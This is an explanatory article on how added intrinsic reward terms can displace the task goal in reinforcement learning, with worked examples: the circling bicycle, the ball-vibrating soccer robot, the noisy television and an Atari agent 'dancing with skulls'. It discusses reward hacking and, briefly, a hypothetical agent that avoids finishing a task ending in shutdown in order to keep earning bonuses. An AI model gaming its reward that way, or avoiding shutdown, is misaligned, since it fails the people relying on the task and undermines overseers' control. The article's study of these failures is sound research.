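# How intrinsic reward terms displace the extrinsic goal in reinforcement learning

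## Rewards, returns and why designers add terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded high scores more likely. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The score for the task itself often comes too rarely, or carries too little information, to learn from, so designers add other rewards, such as a few points for getting closer to the goal or for reaching an unfamiliar place. These additions can make learning possible where it had failed, but they also change what the program learns to maximise, and it may end up collecting the added points without doing the task.

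### States, actions and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. In a maze, the state might consist of the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and the actions might be to walk, turn and pick things up. The agent learns by changing its policy, the rule that specifies an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

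What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one playthrough, from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose one policy earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 10 over four steps, and another earns 3 on the first step and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first policy has a return of 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29 and is better. With γ = 0.5, its return falls to 1 + 0.125 × 10 = 2.25, so the second policy is better.

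Researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over all possible episodes, because the environment and often the policy involve chance. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. A reward function therefore matters for the order in which it ranks policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines a distance between two reward functions that is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward preserves this order, but adding a reward for a new event may change it.

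### When the task reward is too rare

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge shows why designers would take that risk. Its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even under the best play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Until the first reward arrives, every policy the agent has tried has the same return, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking them.

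The remedy is to train the agent on a mixed reward:

r = w_E × r_E + w_I × r_I

Here r_E is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task, such as game points or a correct answer. The designer adds the intrinsic term r_I to guide learning or behaviour, and chooses the weights w_E and w_I. A reward with several added terms has a weight for each. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the mixed return equals w_E times the extrinsic return plus w_I times the intrinsic return, as long as both use the same discount factor. Dividing everything by w_E does not change the order of policies, so only the ratio λ = w_I / w_E affects which policy is best. Burda and colleagues set w_E to 2 and w_I to 1, so λ is one half. Although the agent learns from the mixed reward, the designer judges the result by the extrinsic return.

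Many papers reserve the word "intrinsic" for curiosity and related rewards. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) treats intrinsic motivation as the subfield of reward shaping whose terms should carry over between environments, whereas other shaping rewards are specific to one task. Both kinds are added to the reward in the same way, so one name can cover both.

In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies both the intrinsic and extrinsic parts of the reward, and the intrinsic part may weaken the agent's pursuit of the extrinsic one. Psychologists use "crowding out" for the reverse case, in which outside payment weakens a person's own motivation to do something.

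### Bonuses for progress and for novelty

The oldest kind of added term pays for progress, and it comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, takes the case of a dog that should fetch its owner's slippers. A dog that gets a treat only for the finished job may never get one, since it is unlikely to hit on the whole sequence by chance. So the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet at the word "slippers", later for going near them, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer can watch the dog and raise the standard as it learns. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with algorithms. A designer who writes the bonuses down beforehand has to guess what they will lead to, and some guesses are bad, as with an agent that earns points for balancing a bicycle and may do best by riding in circles. (Only one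 class of terms, the potential-based ones, avoids this in every environment.)

Unlike a progress bonus, a novelty bonus doesn't require the designer to know the route. The simplest adds 1/√N to the reward when the agent enters a state, where N is the number of visits so far. The agent gets 1 point on the first visit, a half on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tried this bonus in small grid mazes where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, with no extrinsic reward until the end. In the larger maze, 16 squares by 16, four of ten runs learned the task with the bonus, while none of the ten runs on the extrinsic reward alone did.

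Counting fails when states rarely repeat exactly, as with video game screens. Burda and colleagues solve this problem with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to reproduce that output on screens the agent has already seen. Its error serves as the bonus because it is small on familiar kinds of screen and large on unfamiliar ones.

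On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus reached a mean score of 8,152, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. An agent that received only the bonus still found more than half of the rooms. New rooms lie behind doors, and the keys that open those doors also score points, which is partly why seeking novelty also serves the task there, at least for a while. The bonus did not help on Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, where the algorithm found no positive rewards with or without it.

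### One reward for a whole team

When several agents work together, they face the same shortage of rewards, and it is also hard to tell which agent earned them. The standard illustration is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to study how AI agents work with people. Players move around a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. They repeat this as many times as they can before time runs out. Each player has six actions: moving in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing.

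A delivered soup brings 20 points to every player. This is a team reward, meaning an extrinsic reward that all agents in the group receive in common, whoever did the work. Since untrained agents almost never complete the sequence, designers add progress bonuses. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, a study of agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, use these values:

| Event | Points | Part of the reward |
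|---|---|---|
| Placing an onion in a pot | 3 | intrinsic |
| Picking up a dish | 0 | none |
| Picking up a cooked soup | 5 | intrinsic |
| Delivering a soup | 20 | extrinsic (team reward) |

One complete soup thus earns 14 points in bonuses (three onions at 3 each and one pick-up at 5) and 20 for delivery. All 14 arrive before the soup reaches the counter. Discounting slightly favours these earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, the value in both papers, the 20 points are worth at most 16.4 at the step when the third onion goes in, because the soup still has to cook. Carroll and colleagues used similar bonuses, including one for picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and reduced them steadily to zero during training.

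The bonuses also help assign credit, because a bonus for an onion ties points to a particular act when it happens. The soup reward doesn't distinguish between players. If one cook does everything and the other spends the episode walking into a wall, both get 20 points per soup. Sheng and Paleja note that when shared successes are rare, it may be unclear which interactions between teammates produced them. Even with bonuses, there is no guarantee that both players learn to act. When Carroll and colleagues trained agents alongside a competent model of a human player, the agents in most kitchens never learned to play well and let the partner earn the reward alone, despite the progress bonuses. The researchers fixed this by first training the agents with copies of themselves.

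### Social terms

Some terms reward an agent for its effect on others. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses the mixed-reward formula with an influence term as the intrinsic reward. To compute this term, the agent compares the probabilities of a teammate's next actions, given what the agent did, with what those probabilities would have been on average had it acted differently. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions.

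Suppose the teammate will turn either left or right. The probability that it turns left is 0.9 after the agent's actual move, but 0.5 when averaged over the alternative moves. The influence reward is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the agent's move doesn't affect the teammate's choice, the two distributions are the same and the reward is zero.

Jaques and colleagues tested the term in two games where each agent has its own extrinsic reward and can gain by exploiting the others. Groups with influence-seeking agents earned more in total than groups without. In one game, where apples are the reward, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a teammate could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside the teammate's own field of view. However, the formula does not require influence to be helpful. Blocking a doorway also changes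 what a teammate does next, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may gain influence in uncooperative ways and that the result may depend on tuning the two weights.

The same idea works with a team reward. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) add a term to the shared reward, equal to a weight α times a measure of how strongly agents can affect one another's next states. They tested α values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 in a task where five pursuers chase a prey, and 0.01 did best.

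Influence is still a means to a better task score. Designers also add terms for outcomes they want for their own sake, or for a later purpose that the score leaves out. For example, a fairness term can subtract points in proportion to the gap between an agent's rewards and those of the other agents. This requires agents to observe each other's rewards, which Jaques and colleagues consider a drawback of some earlier social terms. When all agents receive the same team reward, the gap is always zero, so the term would have to compare something else, such as how much work each agent does.

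Variety is another such outcome. Sheng and Paleja want a pool of teams with different habits, on which they can later train an agent to work with unfamiliar agents, so they give each agent extra reward for actions that are unusual across the pool. They give this variety term a weight of 0.01 and an influence term a weight of 5. The variety term still contributes at least as much to the reward at a typical step, because each term's contribution is its weight times its raw value, and the raw variety value runs from about 0.5 to 1.7 while the raw influence value is around 0.001.

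### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for something a person cares about but cannot easily measure or reward directly. Onions in pots are a proxy for soups on the counter, and the mixed reward as a whole is a proxy for the extrinsic one. (The extrinsic reward is usually a proxy too, for whatever the designer really hoped for, but that is a separate problem.)

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it as a means of control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams. Students who know a subject tend to pass, but students with a strong enough incentive may find ways to pass that require no knowledge, such as cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019)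 describes a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will not be the best ones. A proxy can also fail when the search for a high score leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among cooks who are trying to serve soup, the number of onions put in pots rises with the number of soups served. But training looks for any policy with a high return, including policies that no such cook would follow.

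Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew a "true" reward and a second reward at random, blended the two in varying proportions, and tracked the true return as they optimised the blend increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true return peaked and then fell. The blends have the same form as a designer's mixed reward, but a designer chooses a bonus in the hope that it will help, rather than at random, so the figure does not estimate how often real bonuses fail. It also excludes every case in which the true return levelled off below its maximum without falling.

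## What it means for an added term to displace the goal

An agent that spends its time on bonuses from the start may do worse at the task than it could have, even though its extrinsic return never falls. A definition of displacement has to compare two training runs, rather than two moments in the same run, to cover both this agent and one whose return peaks and then drops.

### The definition

Write J_E(π) for the expected extrinsic return of a policy π. Let π_mix be the policy that a learning algorithm reaches after a fixed amount of training on the mixed reward. Let π_alt be the policy that the same algorithm reaches in the same environment, with the same amount of training, when the designer treats the added term differently. The term displaces the goal when

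J_E(π_mix) < J_E(π_alt)

and the difference between the two is the size of the loss. To treat the term differently may mean leaving it out, giving it a smaller weight, correcting it, or removing it partway through training.

The simplest comparison is with an agent trained without the term, but this is often uninformative. If the extrinsic reward alone teaches the agent nothing, J_E(π_alt) is zero, and even a bonus that wastes most of the agent's time will look harmless. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers often test curiosity and novelty bonuses in environments where agents cannot learn properly without a bonus, so there is no normal behaviour to compare with. Anyone who claims that a term has or hasn't displaced the goal therefore needs to say which alternative they are comparing it with.

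A change in behaviour does not by itself show that an added term has displaced the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured how differently two agents move around a map, on a scale from 0 (they spend the same share of time on every square) to 2 (they never use the same squares). In the smaller of two key-and-door mazes, agents with the visit-count bonus differed from agents without it by 0.40. The agents with the bonus also reached the maximum reward sooner, so the bonus changed how they moved without hurting their performance on the task.

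In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues added a curiosity bonus, with an untuned weight of 0.01, to the score in five Atari games where rewards are rare. Results improved in four. In the fifth, Private Eye, the mean score was about 3,040 with the bonus and 5,020 without it. This is weak evidence about Private Eye, since there were only three runs per setting and the standard errors were roughly 950 and 400, but the definition of displacement requires this comparison between scores with and without the added term.

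### Three forms

The loss can arise in different ways, which call for different remedies.

In a *changed optimum*, the best policy under the mixed reward is worse at the task than the best policy under the extrinsic reward. Longer training does not help, since it brings the agent closer to the wrong policy. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, state what has to hold in every state s and at every time step to rule this out:

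argmax_a Q_E(s, a) = argmax_a [Q_E(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)]

Q_E(s, a) is the expected extrinsic return from taking action a and then following the best policy for the task. Q_I(s, a) is the intrinsic return, already multiplied by its weight, that the agent collects along the way. "Argmax" means the action, or the set of tied actions, with the highest value. The condition is slightly stricter than the definition of displacement requires, because it also excludes a bonus that only breaks a tie between two equally good routes and so does not reduce extrinsic return.

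In *distraction*, the best policy is still the one the designer wants, but the agent doesn't find it during training because the bonus draws it elsewhere. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found a likely example on a map of four connected rooms, where the agent and the goal start in random places. They tried six versions of a bonus and tuned the weight of each. Five led to a lower average reward than training with no bonus, though the gap was small for two of them. Three of the six included a correction designed to guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and two of those still did worse. If that guarantee holds, a changed optimum cannot explain those two results. The agents with bonuses also didn't cover more of the map, and the researchers think the bonuses probably distracted them from the task.

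The remaining form, an *unchecked score*, is a fault in supervision. The mixed return rises during training, but nobody measures the extrinsic return separately. With the Overcooked values from the previous section, a soup earns 14 points in bonuses by the time a cook picks it up and 20 more on delivery. A team that cooks and delivers five soups therefore has a mixed score of 170. If, after more training, the team cooks nine soups but delivers only three and leaves six on worktops, its mixed score rises to 9 × 14 + 3 × 20 = 186. A designer who watches only that total sees progress, even though the points for deliveries have dropped from 100 to 60. Either a changed optimum or distraction could have caused this drop.

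To tell distraction from a changed optimum, the designer can take a policy known to be good at the task, such as a scripted one, and score it on the mixed reward. If it scores higher than the trained agent, the agent has failed to find a policy that earns more of the mixed reward, which points to distraction. If it scores lower, the mixed reward favours the agent's current behaviour over the known good policy, which points to a changed optimum.

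### The bicycle and the soccer robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, they remark that their reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour. Part of each lap leads towards the goal and earns a bonus, and the rest costs nothing. (In Parr's version, where the bonus is for balancing, the explanation is different: turning towards the goal may risk a fall, so the agent does better to keep circling.)

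Klassen reduces the problem to four stops in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between stops costs 1 point in either direction, and the step into the goal earns 100. There is no discounting. The designer adds 3 points for every step between stops in the right direction. Suppose the bicycle is at the second stop:

| Next move | Extrinsic return | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride on to the goal | 98 | 6 | 104 |
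| Go back one stop, then ride to the goal | 96 | 9 | 105 |

Going back lowers the task reward by 2 points but raises the total by 1. The same is true at every later opportunity, so the best policy under the mixed reward never reaches the goal. Discounting can change this. With γ = 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever from the first stop is worth about 51 points, while riding straight to the goal is worth about 103. With γ = 0.999, the figures are about 501 and 106, so shuttling is again the better choice. The best policy also depends on the size of the bonus, and it switches at a particular weight.

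In Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment, the added term therefore seems to have changed which policy is optimal. Confirming this would require comparing the mixed return for reaching the goal in their environment with the mixed return for circling.

The soccer robot is harder to classify. Its task is to score goals, and its designer adds a reward for getting the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Parr attributes this to the accumulated rewards for touching the ball outweighing the reward for scoring, which would be a changed optimum. But a robot that has never scored has had no chance to learn how much reward a goal brings. It might behave the same way even if a goal brought far more reward than all the touches combined, and that would be distraction. Parr's account doesn't include the numbers needed to tell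 which of the two occurred.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) made both cases well known and showed that some bugs of this sort arise from reward terms that are not potential-based. The bicycle and the robot can each return to an earlier state with a net gain in bonuses, then repeat the loop. Under a potential-based term without discounting, the bonuses around any such loop add up to zero.

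### The noisy television and the skulls

Curiosity bonuses can fail without any loop of this kind. A common version rewards the agent for errors in predicting what it will see next. These errors shrink as the agent learns, unless what it sees is random. In the standard thought experiment, the agent watches a television showing static. It can never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never runs out.

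In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms and gave it 1 point for reaching the goal in the room farthest from the start. When trained on that reward alone, the agent didn't find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with long enough training.

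These recoveries suggest that the television distracted the agents. If watching it had been the best policy under the mixed reward, further training should have drawn them towards the screen rather than away from it. Whether the bonus displaced the goal depends on which agent the curious one is compared with. It does no worse than an agent with no bonus, which fails in this maze even without a television. It does worse only than an agent whose bonus ignores random channels.

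The same weakness clearly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In the study that introduced the random-network bonus, Burda and colleagues also trained agents with a bonus for prediction errors. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, so an agent near the edge of a room cannot know whether one more step will take it into the next. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its mean score was 400, against 2,497 for the same algorithm with no bonus. Experience cannot remove this uncertainty, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus as long as it stays near the boundary, and staying there may well have been the best policy under the mixed reward.

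The random-network bonus avoids this trap because the agent has to predict a fixed function of the screen. But it produced an odd habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". The agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that the bonus stays high because such dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

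The agent's dancing with skulls seems better described as distraction than as displacement, since this bonus shrinks as situations become familiar. The dancing often began once the agent had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably, and the agent's mean score was more than three times that of the agent with no bonus. Any loss was in the further rewards, which did exist, that the agent might have found in the same time. Later papers nevertheless treat the dancing as a plain case of displacement. Forbes and colleagues cite it as a bonus altering the best policy, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write that the agent sought the bonus at the expense of playing the game. There is some evidence of a real loss, because Forbes and colleagues got better results in this game by adjusting the bonus wherever it would have changed which action was best for the task.

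An agent trained with an intrinsic bonus can miss a reward even when the bonus hasn't displaced the goal. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two keys for the final doors, although using them earlier brings immediate points. The agent rarely saved them, and Burda and colleagues attribute this to the bonus being too small to offset the points for opening doors early.

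### Two failures that look similar

An agent can also succeed at maximizing its extrinsic reward and still not do what the designer wanted, because that reward was wrong. Burda and colleagues describe how this could happen if the game score were counted across restarts. The agent could collect a reward near the beginning, get itself killed, and repeat this endlessly. Its extrinsic return would be high, whereas under displacement it is low. Retraining without the added term also distinguishes the two problems, provided that the agent can learn without it, because a fault in the extrinsic reward will still be there.

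The terminology is inconsistent. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues and Forbes and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an agent that pursues the added reward at the expense of the real one. *Goal Hijacking*, an essay on intrinsic motivation, reserves "reward hacking" for agents that exploit a faulty stand-in for the true goal, and uses "goal hijacking" for cases where an added term takes over. In one of its examples, an agent's task ends with shutting down, but the agent earns a bonus for every step it stays active. If the bonuses are worth more than the final reward, the agent gets the most reward by never finishing.

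Another related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns behaviour that works throughout training and fails only in new situations. Suppose the serving counter is on the left in every training kitchen. A cook may learn to carry soup to the left, and then take it to a blank wall in a kitchen with the counter on the right. The extrinsic return was as high as it could be during training, so comparing training runs would not have revealed the problem. Researchers can detect displacement, however, by measuring the extrinsic return in the training environment and comparing it with that of a suitable run.

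### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants: extremal, causal, regressional and adversarial.

The extremal variant fits the bicycle example best. In this variant, optimisation leaves the range where the proxy and the goal go together, and a rider trying to reach a destination would not ride in circles. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. A weak learner, for example, might never discover that circling earns reward.

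The soccer robot is an example of causal Goodhart. Good teams touch the ball often and score often because they play well, so a reward for touches can increase touches without increasing scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

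In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy score also selects for noise. In a mixed return, the weighted bonuses take the place of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses such sums and finds that the effect is very weak if the errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, however, higher scores among the top scorers go with worse results. This applies to bonuses only by analogy, because the agent can raise them by its own actions, unlike random errors. It does suggest that a bonus with a capped total is safer than one the agent can collect indefinitely.

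Adversarial Goodhart needs an agent whose goals differ from those of the person setting the measure. One subtype is named after a story about colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant write the breeder's new goal as the old goal plus the authorities' measure. This sum is much like a mixed reward, and riding in circles resembles breeding cobras, but the breeders had aims before the bounty, while an untrained agent has none. The other subtype requires an agent that acts on knowledge of how its overseer will use the measure, which none of the four cases involves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial effects were not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak, but warns that more capable systems might produce them.

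Distraction does not fit any of the variants well, because the same policy is best under both the proxy and the goal, but the agent has not reached it.

### When the extrinsic reward is incomplete

The main objection to the definition is that it treats the extrinsic reward as everything the designer wants. Suppose one cook in Overcooked does all the work and the team delivers ten soups, for 200 points. After the designer adds a fairness term, the cooks share the work and deliver nine, for 180. The fairness term has displaced the goal under this definition, but a designer who cares about fairness for its own sake would consider the loss of 20 points reasonable.

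The objection is sound, and research on multi-objective reinforcement learning starts from a similar position. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) explains that the reward in that field is a list of numbers, one for each objective. A gain on one objective may then require a loss on another. The definition still works, but only after the designer has said which terms are goals and which are means to a goal. A fairness term that is a goal belongs in the extrinsic reward, and so does a bonus for handing items to a teammate if the designer wants cooperation for its own sake.

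The designer also has to say how much of one goal to give up for another. Each soup takes five jobs: three onions, one pick-up and one delivery. The lone cook does 50 jobs and the partner none, a gap of 50. The team that shares the work does 45 jobs, split 23 to 22, a gap of 1. If the designer would give up 1 point to close the gap by one job, the lone cook's team is worth 200 − 50 = 150 and the sharing team 180 − 1 = 179, so the fairness term has worked as intended. If the designer would give up only a quarter of a point per job, the values are 187.5 and 179.75, so the term has displaced the goal.

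This rate can differ from the weight used in training. The designer may train with a larger fairness weight to get the cooks to share at all, and then judge the result at the stated rate. A team can still do badly when fairness is part of the goal. Two cooks who stand still have a gap of zero, but they deliver nothing, so their result is worth less than that of either of the other teams at both rates.

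Andre and Teller (1999) give an example of such a statement in *Evolving Team Darwin United*. They used an evolutionary method, not reinforcement learning, to produce a team for a simulated robot soccer competition, and they needed partial credit for teams that could not yet score. They ranked the parts of the score so that each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball counted in thousandths of a point, kicking it in hundredths, goals in whole points, and winning in tens. They capped the kicking score for each game so that a player could not make up for a missing goal by touching the ball repeatedly. Their stated reason was that winning was "the only real metric for success".

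A strict ranking suits soccer better than fairness. Most designers would trade some soups for fairness and some fairness for soups, but they may not know at what rate until they see how much of one they lose by gaining the other. They can then report soups and gaps separately, as in the multi-objective approach, and leave the choice open. If they choose a rate afterwards, they need to apply it to the comparison run too. Otherwise they could call any displacement a deliberate trade, as Randløv and Alstrøm could have done when their bicycle rode in circles.

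## How the weight of each term decides which goal wins

Adding an intrinsic bonus to the task reward sets an exchange rate between two goals, whether or not the designer intends it. A designer who accepts nine soups instead of ten for a fairer split of the work also sets such a rate. The bonus's weight, λ, is the most extrinsic points that an agent maximising the mixed return will give up for one more intrinsic point.

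### The switching weight

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies. Policy 1 has an extrinsic return of E₁ and an intrinsic return of I₁, before weighting, and policy 2 has returns of E₂ and I₂. Policy 1 is better at the task, so E₁ > E₂, but policy 2 collects more bonuses, so I₂ > I₁. Policy 2 has the higher mixed return when

E₂ + λI₂ > E₁ + λI₁

Collecting the λ terms on one side gives λ(I₂ − I₁) > E₁ − E₂. Since I₂ − I₁ is positive, dividing by it gives

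λ > (E₁ − E₂) / (I₂ − I₁)

The right-hand side is the switching weight, the extrinsic reward lost per point of intrinsic reward gained. The two policies tie when λ equals this weight. If policy 1 collects at least as many bonuses as policy 2, there is no switching weight, and policy 1 wins however large λ is.

For the bicycle at the second stop, riding on has an extrinsic return of 98 and an intrinsic return of 6, while going back first has returns of 96 and 9. The switching weight is (98 − 96)/(9 − 6), or two thirds. Each step in the right direction earned a bonus of 3 points at λ = 1, so the designer would have had to cut the bonus to less than 2 points to make riding on the better choice. This threshold equals the extrinsic return lost by taking one step back and one step forward.

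The formula also works for penalties, which are negative intrinsic returns. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) subtracts a penalty when an action's outcomes differ from those a designer prefers. In its simplest example, the agent chooses once between two actions. One earns nothing and matches the preferred outcomes exactly, so it has no penalty. The other earns 1 point and has a penalty of ln 4, about 1.386. The switching weight is therefore (1 − 0)/(0 + 1.386), or about 0.72. Above that weight, the action that earns nothing becomes the best choice.

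### What happens as the weight rises

With many policies to choose from, the best one may change several times as λ grows. Its extrinsic return can only fall or stay the same. To see why, take two weights a and b, with 0 ≤ a < b. Let policy A be best at weight a and policy B at weight b. Then

E_A + aI_A ≥ E_B + aI_B

E_B + bI_B ≥ E_A + bI_A

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (b − a)(I_B − I_A) ≥ 0, so B collects at least as much intrinsic return as A. The first line also rearranges to E_A − E_B ≥ a(I_B − I_A). The right-hand side is zero or more, so E_A is at least as large as E_B.

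This result concerns the best policy, which a learner may never reach. The added term cannot improve the best policy at the task, but it can help an agent get closer to it. Wu and colleagues trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a penalty that grows with distance from the goal. After two million steps, agents with a penalty weight of 0.01 succeeded 98% of the time, against 90.5% for agents with no penalty, though there were only three runs per setting.

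As λ grows, the extrinsic return of the best policy falls in steps. Plotted against λ, each policy's mixed return is a straight line that starts at its extrinsic return E and has its intrinsic return I as its slope. The best mixed return at each λ is the highest line at that point. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that these highest segments form a chain that bends only upwards, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same for any number of reward terms. Between bends, the best policy and its extrinsic return stay the same. At each bend, a policy with a steeper line becomes the best, and the extrinsic return drops to the height where that line starts.

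Some compromises are not best at any weight. The survey's example is a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. Suppose the single-mineral sites yield 10 units each and the mixed site yields 4 of each mineral. The mixed site is worth 4 + 4λ, which is always less than the larger of 10 and 10λ. An owner who wants some of both minerals cannot get them by adjusting λ, because the best choice jumps from one single-mineral site to the other at λ = 1. If the mixed site yielded 7 of each, it would be best for any λ between about 0.43 and 2.33.

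### A game with a sudden switch

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a small game in which one such step is very large. Two agents each have two actions, a and b. The first agent's opening move takes both agents to a safe state or to a state where they have to coordinate. In the safe state, they receive 9 points whatever they do next. In the coordination state, they receive 10 points if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose differently. There is no discounting.

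In one version the agents also receive bonuses of 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for entering the coordination state and 30 for miscoordinating. Every episode includes the starting state, so its bonus doesn't affect the comparison. Leaving that bonus out, each agent's extrinsic and intrinsic returns are (10, 10) for coordination, (−10, 40) for miscoordination and (9, 0) for the safe choice. The switching weight between coordination and miscoordination is (10 + 10)/(40 − 10), which happens to be two thirds again.

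| λ | Coordination | Miscoordination | Safe choice | Extrinsic return of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 9 | 10 or −10 |
| 0.75 | 17.5 | 20 | 9 | −10 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 9 | −10 |

Devlin and Kudenko ran this version only at λ = 1, where the agents learned to miscoordinate. The other rows are calculated from the payoffs.

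If a designer raised λ gradually from zero, the best policy would stay the same until λ reached two thirds, then switch from producing the best outcome in the game to producing the worst. The safe choice, a mild compromise, is never best because coordination earns more of both rewards.

With a = 0, the second line of the proof rearranges to E_A − E_B ≤ b(I_B − I_A), so the extrinsic loss is at most the weight times the extra intrinsic return. In the game at λ = 1, the limit is 30 points and the actual loss is 20. When λ is just above two thirds, the limit and the loss are almost equal. Wu and colleagues give a version that requires no knowledge of the policies. If the intrinsic term varies by at most C at any step, the loss is at most λC/(1 − γ), which is 1 point when γ = 0.99, C = 1 and λ = 0.01.

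They also derive a weight that is guaranteed to be safe. If the best action for the task beats every other action by at least Δ in extrinsic return in every state, then the best policy stays the same as long as λC/(1 − γ) is less than Δ. This condition can be much stricter than necessary. In the game, coordination beats the safe choice by only 1 point, and total bonuses differ by up to 40, so the same reasoning guarantees safety only for weights below 1/40. The true switch comes at a weight about 27 times as large, because the 40 points go to the policy that is 20 points worse, while the guarantee must also cover the case where they go to the one that is only 1 point worse.

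### Small bonuses that accumulate

In this game an agent can collect each bonus only once per episode. When a bonus recurs, its size at a single step is a poor measure of its share of the return. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal. Stepping in earns a final reward R and ends the episode. Staying outside earns a weighted bonus b at every step.

Waiting for one step brings b and delays R. The delayed reward is worth only γR, so the delay costs (1 − γ)R. Waiting therefore pays when

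b > (1 − γ)R

On the next step the agent faces the same choice, so if waiting gives a higher return once, it always does, and the best policy never enters the goal. The discounted bonuses sum to b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ), which exceeds R under the same condition. For R = 1, a bonus of just over 0.01 per step is enough when γ = 0.99, falling to just over 0.001 when γ = 0.999.

The distance to the goal does not affect this threshold if the agent also collects the bonus on the way there. If it can collect the bonus only elsewhere, the threshold falls with distance, because discounting reduces the value of the final reward. For a goal 100 steps away, with γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.0037.

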